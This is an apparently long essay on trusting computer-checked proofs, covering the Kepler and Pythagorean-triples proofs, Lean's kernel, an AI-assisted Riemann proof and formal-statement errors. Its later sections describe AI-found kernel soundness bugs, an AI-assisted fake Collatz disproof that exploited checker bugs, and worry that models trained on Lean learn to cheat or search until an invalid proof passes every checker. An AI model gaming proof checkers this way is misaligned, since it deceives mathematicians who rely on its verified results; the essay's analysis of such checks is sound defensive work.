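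The formal proof uses Isabelle for the tame graphs because Isabelle can translate a logical formula into an ordinary program, run the program, and accept the result as a theorem. HOL Light's kernel does not allow this shortcut. It is much faster, but it requires trusting the translation and the software that runs the program. Hales reports experiments by Solovyev suggesting that HOL Light could check the tame graphs without the shortcut in about 3,000 hours.

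At least three parties have run the whole verification: the team, Josef Urban, and an anonymous referee of the 2017 paper. Mark Adams also exported the main part of the proof to another proof assistant, HOL Zero, which verified it.

### What was wrong with the original

The team corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. The errata in the 2009 revision include a misplaced decimal point (0.2274 for 0.02274), a definition omitted from the published version, and a lemma whose proof relied on a bound that Hales and Ferguson had not established. Repairing that proof required new calculations.

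The most significant problem was a gap in the argument for what Hales calls the main estimate. Hales and Ferguson wanted to simplify a cluster by sliding a group of balls around the central one until the group was close enough to another ball to be joined to it in the graph. This would not change the quantities that mattered, but they had overlooked the possibility that some other ball might get in the way first. Hales noticed the gap while preparing a more detailed text for formalisation. The repair shows that no ball can block the movement, because the arrangement that would put one there also keeps it too far away to collide. The original claim was therefore true, but its proof fills about thirteen pages of the revision.

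This gap was in the written mathematics, which Thomas reports the referees had checked successfully. They had barely looked at the program that produced the list of tame graphs, but when Tobias Nipkow and Gertrud Bauer formalised the list, they found that it was complete, though it contained 5,128 graphs where 2,771 would have been enough. The Java program did have a bug, in a shortcut that exploits symmetry. The original calculation never reached the faulty lines, but the bug later caused two graphs to be left out of an early draft of the revised proof. So the referees' confidence in each part of the proof was not a very good guide to where the errors were.

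Hales and colleagues replaced the 1998 proof with one that a program could check. They state that they formalised a different text and different programs, and so cannot say that the original is free of errors. Nobody, including the referees, ever finished checking the 1998 proof.

### What Hales would change, and the doubt that remains

The theorem about tame graphs was proved in Isabelle, and the rest of the proof is in HOL Light. Hales translated the theorem's statement by hand, and HOL Light accepts the translation as an assumption. He calls this step "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". If the translated definition of "tame" let in a graph that the Isabelle definition excludes, the list of tame graphs might be incomplete for the main proof, and neither program would detect the error.

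This is a much smaller worry than the one the referees had. The translation involves copying definitions, not mathematical reasoning, and a person who knows both systems can compare the two versions. Both systems use the same file for the list of graphs. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison produced another translation, partly by machine, but nobody had yet compared it with Hales's translation when he wrote his retrospective.

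If Hales were to start again, he would probably use a single proof assistant for the whole proof. He would also avoid formalising old code. The program that generates the graphs goes back to about 1993. Hales wrote a Java version with no thought of verification, which was translated into ML, then Isabelle, then HOL Light, and he had to verify the HOL Light version. The program stored the same information in several places, so the team had to prove repeatedly that the copies agreed. Hales calls this "a very unpleasant experience" and says that better methods of generating the graphs were available.

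Hales would also like to write the proof only once. Flyspeck had one text for people and another for the computer, and keeping them consistent took considerable effort. A second version would use a restricted form of English from which software could generate the formal text. He thinks a better choice of inequalities and more modern methods might let the whole calculation run on a single laptop.

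### The price of making it checkable

The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that some machine solutions are too hard for us to check. The Kepler proof looked like a clear example in 2003, but the difficulty lay in the form of the proof and in asking referees to judge a manuscript and its code by reading them. Most of that difficulty went away once the team had put the proof into a form that a computer program could check. *Proving the Kepler Conjecture*, from Cambridge University Press, points out that we then have to trust the proof checker, but that it is far simpler than the proof.

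Hales worked on the conjecture full time from January 1994, and Ferguson joined him for most of that period, so finding the proof took them perhaps eight work-years. Making it checkable took about 20 work-years. In this case, checking the proof was harder than finding it, at least the first time. The referees could hardly have done this work themselves, since much of it consisted of inventing a better proof, and the person who had found the original was best placed to do that.

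The same approach would not have worked for every long proof. The Riemann proof, which exists because AI can now write proofs of this length, has 17 million lines. At Flyspeck's rate of 25,000 lines per work-year, people would have needed almost 700 work-years to write it, although lines in different systems are only roughly comparable.

But the 20 work-years of effort don't need to be repeated. Anyone who doubts the Kepler conjecture today can rerun the entire verification, and the slowest part takes less than a week on 32 processor cores.

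## The 200-terabyte proof: too long to read, routine to check

In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for a solution to the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether you can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. Before 2016 the best partial result was a colouring of the numbers up to 7,664. *Everything's Bigger in Texas* (Heule, 2016), a talk about the problem, mentions a 2015 PhD thesis that conjectured the answer was yes. The answer is no, because such a colouring is possible only up to 7,824, and Graham paid the $100.

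### The problem as a formula

Heule, Kullmann and Marek solved the problem with SAT solvers, programs that decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. They gave each number n a variable xₙ, which is true if n is red and false if n is blue. Each triple then becomes two clauses, which are conditions joined by "or". For 3, 4 and 5 they are:

- x₃ or x₄ or x₅
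- not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅

The first means that at least one of the three numbers is red, and the second that at least one is blue. There are 9,472 triples among the numbers up to 7,825, so the formula has 18,944 clauses. The formula for 7,824 is the same except that it lacks the 14 clauses for the seven triples containing 7,825. A 19-line C program writes the formula, which takes up 407 kilobytes on the project's web page at UT Austin.

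Some of the triples don't matter. The number 3 is only in the triple 3, 4, 5, so if a colouring works for all the other triples, you can make it work for this one by changing the colour of 3 if necessary. Heule and colleagues therefore dropped that triple, and they repeated the argument until 7,336 triples were left. They also made the number 2,520 red, because swapping the two colours throughout turns any good colouring in which it is blue into one in which it is red.

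### Cube-and-conquer

The simplified formula was still much too hard for a SAT solver to handle in one go, so Heule and colleagues used cube-and-conquer, a method that combines two kinds of solver.

The first kind of solver splits the problem into cases. To choose where to split, it tries colouring a number red and follows the consequences (if 6 and 8 are red, for example, 10 has to be blue), then does the same with blue. Each trial shortens some clauses from three terms to two, and shorter clauses force a colour sooner. The solver looks for a number that produces many short clauses whichever colour it gets, a method called the look-ahead heuristic, and splits the problem into a red case and a blue case. It then repeats the process within each case. The list of colours that defines a case is called a "cube".

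Heule and colleagues stopped splitting when a case had about 3,000 two-term clauses, which gave them a million cases. The easiest cases fix the colours of only 12 numbers, and others fix as many as 49. The look-ahead solver then divided each case into tens of thousands of smaller ones.

The second kind of solver handles the small cases. It guesses colours and follows the consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Then it identifies the combination of colours that caused the contradiction and adds a clause forbidding it, so that it never explores that combination again. It records each added clause in a log. Eventually it derives the empty clause, which has no terms and so cannot be satisfied. This shows that the case contains no good colouring.

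The splitting took 21,900 processor-hours and the solving 13,200. Together they took about two days on 800 processor cores. The method reduced the 2^7,825 possible colourings to roughly 2^40, or about a trillion.

Much of this depended on guesswork. With the standard look-ahead settings, the work would have taken about 300,000 processor-hours. Heule adjusted the settings by hand until the estimate fell to 35,000, and the paper calls the resulting constants "magic". Nobody has to know why they work to trust the proof, because the checker never uses them and bad settings could only have slowed the search.

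### How a program checks the log

SAT solvers are complicated and have a history of bugs, so a solver's bare answer that no colouring exists would not be very convincing. The log allows a much simpler program to confirm it. Here is a small example, in which the first four clauses are the problem and the last two are the logged deductions:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or c
4. not a or not c
5. a (from 1 and 2)
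6. the empty clause (from 5, 3 and 4)

To check line 5, the program assumes the opposite, "not a". Clause 1 then forces b to be true, but clause 2 requires either a or "not b", and both are now false. This contradiction means a must be true. Line 6 requires no assumption. Clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 then forces c to be true, and clause 4 fails, so the four original clauses can't all be true together.

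The project page has a miniature version of the problem: colour the numbers 1 to 9 red or blue so that no three different numbers with a + b = c are all the same colour. There are 512 colourings, and a log of four lines rules them all out. The first line is that 1 and 4 can't both be blue. If they were, 3 would have to be red (because 1 + 3 = 4) and so would 5 (1 + 4 = 5). Then 2 would have to be blue (2 + 3 = 5), and so would 8 (3 + 5 = 8). That makes 6 red (2 + 4 = 6) and 9 red (1 + 8 = 9). But 3 + 6 = 9, and all three are red. The steps in a real log are longer but no more difficult.

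The simplifications need a slightly more general rule. Colouring 2,520 red doesn't follow from the clauses, and it would rule out half of any good colourings. The rule allows such a step if a formula that has solutions still has at least one afterwards.

The checker must also confirm that the million cases cover every possibility. Some pairs of cases are identical except that a certain number is red in one and blue in the other. If neither contains a good colouring, the larger case that the solver split to make them doesn't contain one either. The checker keeps merging pairs like this until, after 999,999 merges, it reaches the whole problem. This part of the proof takes up 365 megabytes.

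The whole check took about 16,000 processor-hours, or 20 hours on 800 cores. In July 2016, two months after Heule and colleagues announced the result, Inquirer.net ran the headline "Math puzzle solved, but it will take 10 billion years to verify". Other newspapers gave 10 billion years as the time a person would need to read the proof, so Inquirer.net had confused reading the proof with verifying it, which a program had already done.

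### What the 68 gigabytes contain

The log took up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes after compression, which was still too much to share. Heule and colleagues instead published the list of small cases without the deductions. Because the cases form a tree, the list needs only one term per case and fits into 68 gigabytes.

Anyone who has the list can run the solver on it to regenerate the deductions, which takes about 13,000 processor-hours, and then check them, which takes another 16,000. The file is a set of instructions for producing a proof, and it saves the 21,900 hours of splitting. But Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, found that the link to the file was dead as of August 2026, so anyone without a copy would have to do the splitting again.

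### Checkers that are themselves proved correct

The first checker was an ordinary program that nobody had proved correct. The proof didn't list which earlier clauses each deduction relied on, so the checker had to find them, and the code that does this quickly is complicated.

Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, moved that work out of the checker. Another program adds hints to the log, like the "from 1 and 2" in the example above, and the checker only has to follow them. This makes the checker simple enough to print in full in 25 lines of Python. They also wrote a version in the proof assistant Rocq (then called Coq), proved that it never accepts a log for a formula that has a solution, and used Rocq to turn it into a program. Because the proof covers every possible log, wrong hints can make the checker reject a good log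 but not accept a bad one.

They then regenerated the whole triples proof with hints, which increased its size to 389 terabytes. Checking it took 2,608 processor-days, or about 63,000 hours, but never more than 67 megabytes of memory, because the checker reads the proof in small pieces instead of loading it all at the start.

Nobody now had to trust the solver or the first checker, but two gaps remained. First, the verified checker could not yet handle the simplification of the formula. An extended version of the checker, described in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), closed that gap. Second, the formula still had to be connected to the original question about colouring numbers. In *Formally Proving the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Conjecture*, Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2017) stated the question in Rocq and proved that if the formula has no solution, then no good colouring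 exists. They also proved that splitting the problem into cases and combining the results is valid.

*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes the entire proof as formally verified, which is very nearly right. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp ran the million cases in parallel, but the code that handed them out was unverified, so one has to trust that it didn't skip any. They could have closed this gap by having a single verified program go through all the cases, but it would have run for several years.

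### Longer proofs, and what length costs

The triples proof did not stay the largest for long. Schur number five is the largest n for which you can colour the numbers 1 to n with five colours so that no a, b and c of the same colour satisfy a + b = c (a and b may be equal). *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) proved that it is 160. A computer can find a good colouring of the numbers up to 160 in less than a minute. Showing that there is none for 161 took 14 processor-years and produced a log about ten times as long as the one for the triples. With hints, the log fills more than two petabytes (2,000 terabytes) even after compression, and a verified checker accepted all of it.

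As with the triples, the positive half of such a problem is easy to check. In a variant where a and b must be different, mathematicians had conjectured since the 1950s that five colours could not get past 196. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) gives five lists, one for each colour, that together cover 1 to 207. Confirming that they work means checking 10,609 sums, which a patient person could do by hand.

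The negative half takes a lot of computing. The table compares the processor-hours needed to find three such proofs and to check them with verified checkers. The checking times for the first two include the time spent adding the hints.

| Result | Log with hints | Finding | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples (2016) | 389 TB | 35,000 | 83,000 |
| Schur number five (2017) | 2,180 TB, compressed | 123,000 | 316,000 |
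| A van der Waerden number (2026) | 25.9 TB | 4,000 | 1,100 |

The last row is Szeider's proof that however you colour the numbers 1 to 312 red or blue, there will be three equally spaced red numbers or eighteen equally spaced blue ones. Checking now takes less computation relative to finding than it used to, partly because newer solvers write the hints themselves, but the two still take similar amounts. The log is a record of the search, so a long search leaves a lot to check. A very long proof of this kind is routine to check only for people with access to a large computer. This is a real limitation, but it doesn't depend on how much anyone can read or understand.

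Storage is less of a problem than it was. Szeider's program checks the log while the solver is still writing it, then discards it. He tried this on the theorem that any 30 points in the plane, no three in a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Every check succeeded, and none of the 174 terabytes the solvers produced had to be stored. But Szeider doesn't claim to have proved the theorem in Lean, because the version of the program he used recorded the results for different cases as assumptions that contradict one another. Fixing this would mean solving all the cases again.

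A short answer can be harder to check than a long proof. In 2008 Kouril and Paul used special-purpose hardware to calculate another van der Waerden number, 1,132, without producing a proof. Anyone who doubts this four-digit answer has to redo the calculation in some other way. Wrong answers are sometimes published. The standard online encyclopedia of number sequences gives 43 as the number of essentially different ways to attack every square of a 16 × 16 chessboard with as few queens as possible. Rostami and Bright corrected this to 371 in 2025, and Szeider has confirmed their figure with a proof checked in Lean.

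Logs are now standard for SAT solvers. The annual solver competition requires them, and CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* says the organisers use verified checkers to audit the results.

### Is it mathematics?

The main objection to the triples proof, which Kullmann conceded, was that it doesn't explain why the threshold is 7,825. Evelyn Lamb, in the news report that the University of Texas at Austin reprinted, suggested that if mathematicians want to understand mathematics and not just collect facts, a solution based on theory seems better than a computer search through the possibilities.

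The proof does give part of a reason. If 2,520 is red, then every good colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 gives the same colours to 2,304 of them. Among these, 5,180 and 5,865 are always red, while 625 and 7,800 are always blue. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² = 625² + 7,800²,

so 7,825 can't be red and can't be blue. This explains the last step nicely. But then one wants to know why those four numbers always get those colours, and the only known answer is that the computer ruled out everything else. So I think the critics are right that an explanation is missing.

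Heule agrees that a shorter proof would have been preferable. He thinks the size matters only because it shows what solvers can now do, and says we can check such proofs "no matter their size". He also doubts that every problem of this kind has a compact proof, and thinks there may be no proof of this theorem shorter than a terabyte. In the 2016 talk, though, he said there might be a short proof that no good colouring of all the whole numbers exists, but probably not one that the colourings stop at exactly 7,825. He called short statements that have only very long proofs "alien truths".

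In 2014 a SAT solver produced a 13-gigabyte proof of a special case of the Erdős discrepancy problem, and a year later Terence Tao proved the general theorem in the traditional way. So a huge computer proof doesn't rule out a better one. But the computer proof gives the exact sequence length at which the bound in the special case becomes impossible to meet, which Tao's doesn't.

Heule and colleagues conjecture that a threshold like 7,825 exists for any number of colours. They point out that each number of colours might have only proofs like theirs, and that these might grow in length so fast that the general statement can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics. In that case, a program could in principle check the result for three colours, then four, then five, but nobody could prove that the pattern continues.

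## What must still be trusted after a program has checked a proof

The verified checkers that accepted the triples proof only had to follow chains of "or" conditions. The Riemann hypothesis is about complex numbers and infinite sums, so a program that checks a proof of it has to handle a much richer language, which leaves more room for bugs. In July 2026, four months before Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Lean's kernel and a recent version of the main alternative checker both accepted an invalid "disproof" of another famous conjecture.

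### How Lean limits what has to be trusted

When someone compiles a Lean file, a large program called the elaborator translates it into a much more basic language and fills in the steps the author left out. The kernel then checks the result. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a paper on a theorem proved in Lean, calls the kernel the "trusted computing base".

Lean's kernel has more to do than HOL Light's. It handles inductive types, which are definitions that list the ways to build a kind of object. For example, 0 is a natural number, and adding 1 to a natural number gives another. The kernel derives the rule of proof by induction from this definition. It must also reject definitions that would lead to a contradiction, and the rules for doing so get complicated when one definition is used inside another.

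Lean has a statement called False that should have no proof. Anyone who had a proof of it could prove any other statement in one more step, so a single contradiction would make Lean useless for checking proofs. People who look for soundness bugs therefore try to get a kernel to accept a proof of False.

The elaborator causes a different problem because users can extend it. Mathematicians do this to add their own notation and automation, but it also lets a Lean file contain programs that run while the file compiles, and these can read and write other files on the computer. An author could even redefine the word "theorem", so that the text on the screen no longer means what it appears to mean.

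It is therefore safer to compile an untrusted file in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and write the result to an export file. The export file lists every definition, theorem and proof in the kernel's basic language and contains nothing that can run. A checker on a clean system then reads this file. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which does this and also compares the exported theorem with a statement the user wrote in advance.

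Even then, the user still has to trust several things:

- the formal statement, which has to mean what people think it means
- the logic, meaning the axioms and rules, which have to be consistent
- the checker, which has to apply those rules correctly
- the compiler that turned the checker into a working program, and the hardware that runs it

The logic is probably the least of these worries. Mario Carneiro, building on work by Benjamin Werner, showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when the usual axioms of set theory remain consistent after adding, for every whole number n, the axiom that at least n "inaccessible cardinals" exist. These are a kind of very large infinite number that set theorists have studied for about a century without finding a contradiction.

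For the Riemann hypothesis, we only need Lean's logic to be consistent. If the hypothesis were false, the zeta function would have a zero in the wrong place, and a long enough calculation would show this. Lean could check that calculation and so prove the hypothesis false. If it could also prove the hypothesis true, its logic would be inconsistent.

Hardware faults are easy to guard against by running the check again on another machine, since a random fault is very unlikely to recur at the same step. A compiler bug is a little more worrying because it would affect every run. But people have written Lean checkers in several programming languages, which use different compilers.

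### The checks on the Riemann proof

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof described as verified in Lean (Xataka, *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*). Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in a joint statement, which menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* dates to 13:55 on 21 November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks and published a log.

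Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), dozens of other people did the same. Compiling the files is necessary but doesn't settle much by itself. The code could be malicious, and Lean has a command called "sorry" that stands in for a missing proof. A file that uses it still compiles, with a warning.

Listing the axioms reveals such gaps. Lean treats "sorry" as an extra axiom, and Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* explains that one command prints every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those that come in through earlier theorems. (Lean FRO is the non-profit organisation that develops Lean.) The list should contain only three:

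- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- One can choose an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- If one decides to treat certain objects as equivalent, one can form a new collection in which they are equal.

Mathematicians use all three routinely. The five main theorems of the Riemann proof depend on nothing else, so they don't assume the hypothesis itself or any missing step. In a note that Zvi quotes, Alpöge likewise says that he and Claude formalised the arguments "without assumptions".

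The next check was whether the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib already had a one-line definition, which Alpöge did not write. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis as part of work for the library. Two separate tools, comparator and a similar function in the checker con-leche, confirmed that the new theorem matches Mathlib's definition. Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive another statement known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

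The other main theorems cover a generalisation of the hypothesis to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader versions proposed for other L-functions.

A reader might still worry that someone had tampered with the proof file, or that code inside it behaved differently on different machines. ENTER.CO reports that an independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection produced exactly the same 61.5-billion-byte file.

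Sutherland then ran checkers other than Lean's own on the exported proof. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the language Rust, accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, using 80 parallel threads. Con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third checker, lean4lean, went through the files one by one. It reached its limit on the number of steps for five files, but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check with nanoda, which accepted 1,484,729 definitions and theorems, according to IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*.

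Nanoda's run comes to at most 37 processor-hours, far less than the inequalities in the much shorter Kepler proof had needed.

*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) lists two of Sutherland's checks that were still running on the afternoon of 22 November: a pass over the full export with Lean's official kernel and an end-to-end check. The official kernel had already accepted each file separately, so both repeated earlier checking under stricter conditions.

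### Which checkers people have proved correct

News reports differ on which of these checkers have been proved sound. ENTER.CO names nanoda and con-leche. Mint, which follows the joint statement more closely, names con-leche and another checker called con-ron. Mint's account is more plausible, because nanoda had a soundness bug in July 2026, which a correct soundness proof would have ruled out.

| Checker | Proved sound? | Result on the Riemann proof |
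|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | No | Accepted every file separately |
| nanoda | No | Accepted the full export |
| con-leche | Yes | Accepted the full export |
| con-ron | Yes | Accepted, according to the joint statement |
| lean4lean | Partly | Accepted every file separately |

Lean4lean is a long-running attempt to get a soundness proof for Lean's own kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented it as the first complete alternative to the official kernel of Lean 4. The official kernel is written in C++, but Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean so that people could use Lean to prove things about it. It could check all of Mathlib, but was 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. The soundness proof was still incomplete in September 2026, and inductive types were among the last parts missing.

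A soundness proof also depends on assumptions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. So if a checker accepts everything that Lean's rules allow, a proof that it never accepts a false theorem must assume something that Lean's axioms can't prove, such as the existence of additional large infinite sets.

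Some program also has to check the soundness proof. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares checkers by running them all on the same tests, includes a Lean library named con-leche. This library probably contains con-leche's soundness proof, in which case we trust con-leche partly because other kernels have accepted it. That looks circular, but it is still progress, because a mistake that affects the library would have to occur in far less material than the Riemann proof, and people can study the library at leisure before anyone relies on it. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, nanoda checks the library in about 85 seconds on four threads.

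### The false disproof of July 2026

Two soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel became known within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. To exploit the bug, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* notes that such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Anyone who used comparator was safe.

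The second bug was more serious. According to the Collatz conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with the help of AI. It contained no "sorry", and the kernel accepted it.

The kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated kind of inductive definition. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a new version the same day. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warns that the bug could be exploited even against people who used comparator. An export file keeps malicious code away from the kernel, but that doesn't help if the kernel fails to check what is in the file.

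Ordinary users were unlikely to trigger the bug by accident. The elaborator checks the part that the kernel skipped, so a special program had to send the bad definition directly to the kernel. The developers concluded that the fault was in the kernel's code and that Lean's logic was unaffected.

A second checker is supposed to catch errors like this, but the Collatz disproof got past one of those too. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that a week-old version of the checker nanoda accepted the disproof because of a bug unrelated to the one in the official kernel. That version did examine the part that the official kernel skipped, but wrongly accepted something in it.

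Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug in nanoda, and its developers had fixed it a week before the report about Lean. So an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced that month because models had become good enough to find them.

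Kumar's disproof was a playful way to publicise his company, not an attempt to mislead mathematicians. The company uses Candle, a proof checker that he co-wrote and that has its own soundness proof. Anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat.

In an earlier search for such bugs, in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Unless the developers introduced both July bugs after that search, it missed at least one of them. A clean result from one model is therefore weak evidence that the next will find nothing. But each bug found and reported makes the kernel safer, and Lean's developers now work with AI research teams that have access to unreleased models.

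### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026 Max and Thomas, who both know these tools well, bet $256 on whether a flaw in an AI-generated Lean proof will go unnoticed. The proof must be of an apparently significant result, be published within a year, and pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time examining and discussing it. Max wins if it then takes 48 hours or more for anyone to discover a soundness bug or a subtle mistake in the formal statement. Otherwise Thomas wins. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

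Max has used and studied formal methods for about eight years. He expects AI companies to train models heavily on proving theorems in Lean, because a program can check the answers, and he thinks models trained this way learn to cheat. His background in computer security has also taught him never to assume that a system is secure. Some attacks disturb a computer's physical memory, which reasoning about the software would not reveal. People are also bad at spotting malicious code by eye.

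Thomas works for the Mathlib Initiative, where he writes and reviews code that extends Lean. He agrees that there are more soundness bugs to find and that some AI system will exploit one, but he thinks experts will notice quickly.

One of his reasons is that exploits tend to be brittle. A bad definition may get past the kernel and still cause an error elsewhere. The bad definition in the Collatz disproof fails as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary Lean source, and a program could run this test on every definition in a library. Another reason is that the commands needed to interfere with Lean are distinctive and easy to search for, however strange the rest of the code looks. An exploit of the kernel also has to pass through the export file, which experts can analyze without running any of the author's code.

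The hardest case for Thomas is a small exploit inside an enormous proof, which he acknowledges is completely different from a small proof that people can read. A model can easily write 100 million lines. Automated tests would have to do most of the checking, and they find only the kinds of problems someone thought to test for.

The Collatz disproof doesn't settle the argument. The bug report came three days after publication, which is more than 48 hours, but it isn't clear when experts first seriously examined the disproof. The Riemann proof is a better example of what Max has in mind, since it is huge, important and largely the work of an AI system, and experts have examined it. No one has found a fatal flaw in it, but if someone did now, Max would have a strong claim to the money.

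Both want the bet to draw attention to the problem, and they agree on some remedies. They would like funding for the people who maintain Lean's kernel, and they would like people to be more suspicious of new definitions, which can make a theorem mean something other than what it seems to.

### When agreement between checkers counts as evidence

If two checkers each let through one invalid proof in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, only one invalid proof in a million gets past both. Cross-checking relies on this reasoning. It works well for accidental errors, but it can fail in two ways.

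First, the checkers' mistakes may be related. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as derived directly from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation". Lean4lean had the July bug too, because Carneiro had carried over the way the official kernel handles inductive types. Another checker, sonanoda, started as a copy of nanoda, according to the Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*. By contrast, kiota's developer wrote it from scratch, and according to *Checker "kiota"*, it computes some information that other checkers read from the export file. Agreement between kiota and nanoda is therefore better evidence than agreement between sonanoda and nanoda.

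People who write proof checkers independently may still make the same mistake if the rules are unclear. Nobody has written a complete mathematical description of Lean's logic that exactly matches what the kernel does, so someone writing a new checker sometimes has to look at how the official kernel behaves. Inductive types are especially difficult, and researchers are still working on the theory behind them.

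A newer concern is that the same AI could write both a proof and the program that checks it. The two might then share a misunderstanding of Lean's rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all of a checker called vow-lean-kernel. Its page on the Arena, *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, describes it as "sound-by-construction" on whatever it accepts. But of the site's 97 invalid test cases, it accepts two, rejects 84 and declines to judge 11. Nanoda and lean4lean accept none of the 97. If Claude also wrote a proof that vow-lean-kernel accepted, the shared origin would be a poor reason to reject the proof, but the checker's verdict should not count as independent confirmation.

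Cross-checking can also fail if someone searches for the rare faulty proof that every checker accepts. The bugs in Lean's kernel and in nanoda were unrelated, yet the Collatz disproof exploited both. Anyone who can run the checkers can keep trying until something passes, and an AI system can make a great many attempts. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a system that generates many proofs and keeps the ones the checkers accept will also keep any that pass only because of bugs.

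Adding more checkers makes it harder to find an invalid proof that they all accept, because the proof must exploit a mistake in every one. But against a capable and persistent searcher, it matters more that at least one checker has no exploitable mistakes. A soundness proof is valuable for this reason, since one sound checker will reject every invalid proof whatever is wrong with the rest.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at the same time. After July that is less reassuring than it sounds, but there is much more reason to trust this proof than there was to trust the Collatz disproof. To be wrong, the proof would have to exploit a bug in the official kernel and another in nanoda, both of which people had recently examined and repaired. It would also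 have to get past con-leche and con-ron, which would require a fault in their soundness proofs, or in the compilers or machines used to run the checkers. Sutherland put the chance that something odd is going on at "approximately zero", and it's hard to see a good reason to disagree.

Most proofs don't receive this much attention. Dozens of people set aside their work to check the Riemann proof, but few would do so for an AI system's thousandth lemma about partial differential equations. Lean FRO therefore plans to make outside checking routine by February 2027. It intends to ship Lean with comparator and several independently written kernels, and to let users run a proof through all of them with one command.

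## Whether the statement checked is the statement meant

A proof checker that never makes a mistake can still certify the wrong theorem, because only people can judge whether a formal statement means what they intended. This problem was easier to overlook when formalising a long proof took years, because the people doing it worked with the definitions throughout. AI systems now do the same work in hours or days, and most of the result may go unread.

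### How a small slip makes a hard theorem easy

A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors, not counting itself. For example, 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Whether an odd number can be perfect is one of the oldest questions in mathematics. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that no odd number greater than 1 is perfect, but leaves out "not counting itself" when writing the definition. Every number greater than 1 is divisible by 1 and itself, and these already add up to more than the number. Under the faulty definition, no number greater than 1 is perfect, and the theorem has a two-line proof. Every checker would accept the proof because it is valid for the definition as written.

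Comparator wouldn't help if the slip was in the statement the user wrote in advance, but testing the definition would. Anyone who tried to prove that 6 is perfect would find the mistake at once. It also helps to use definitions that many other people have already relied on, such as the Mathlib definitions used in the Riemann proof.

The risk depends on how many definitions a statement needs. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of AI models on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, rates the risk as relatively low for its own problems, since they generally involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the seven million-dollar problems, is at the other extreme. The conjecture is that two quantities attached to certain curves are equal, and Kevin Buzzard pointed out in November 2025 that Mathlib had no definition of either. Anyone stating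 it in Mathlib would have had to write both definitions first, and could have got either wrong.

### What Erdős asked and what he meant

Buzzard made that remark in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a forum discussion. Anh Nguyễn started it after the company Harmonic announced that its AI system Aristotle had solved a problem of Paul Erdős by itself and proved the answer in Lean. Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Before anyone got excited, Buzzard wanted someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right.

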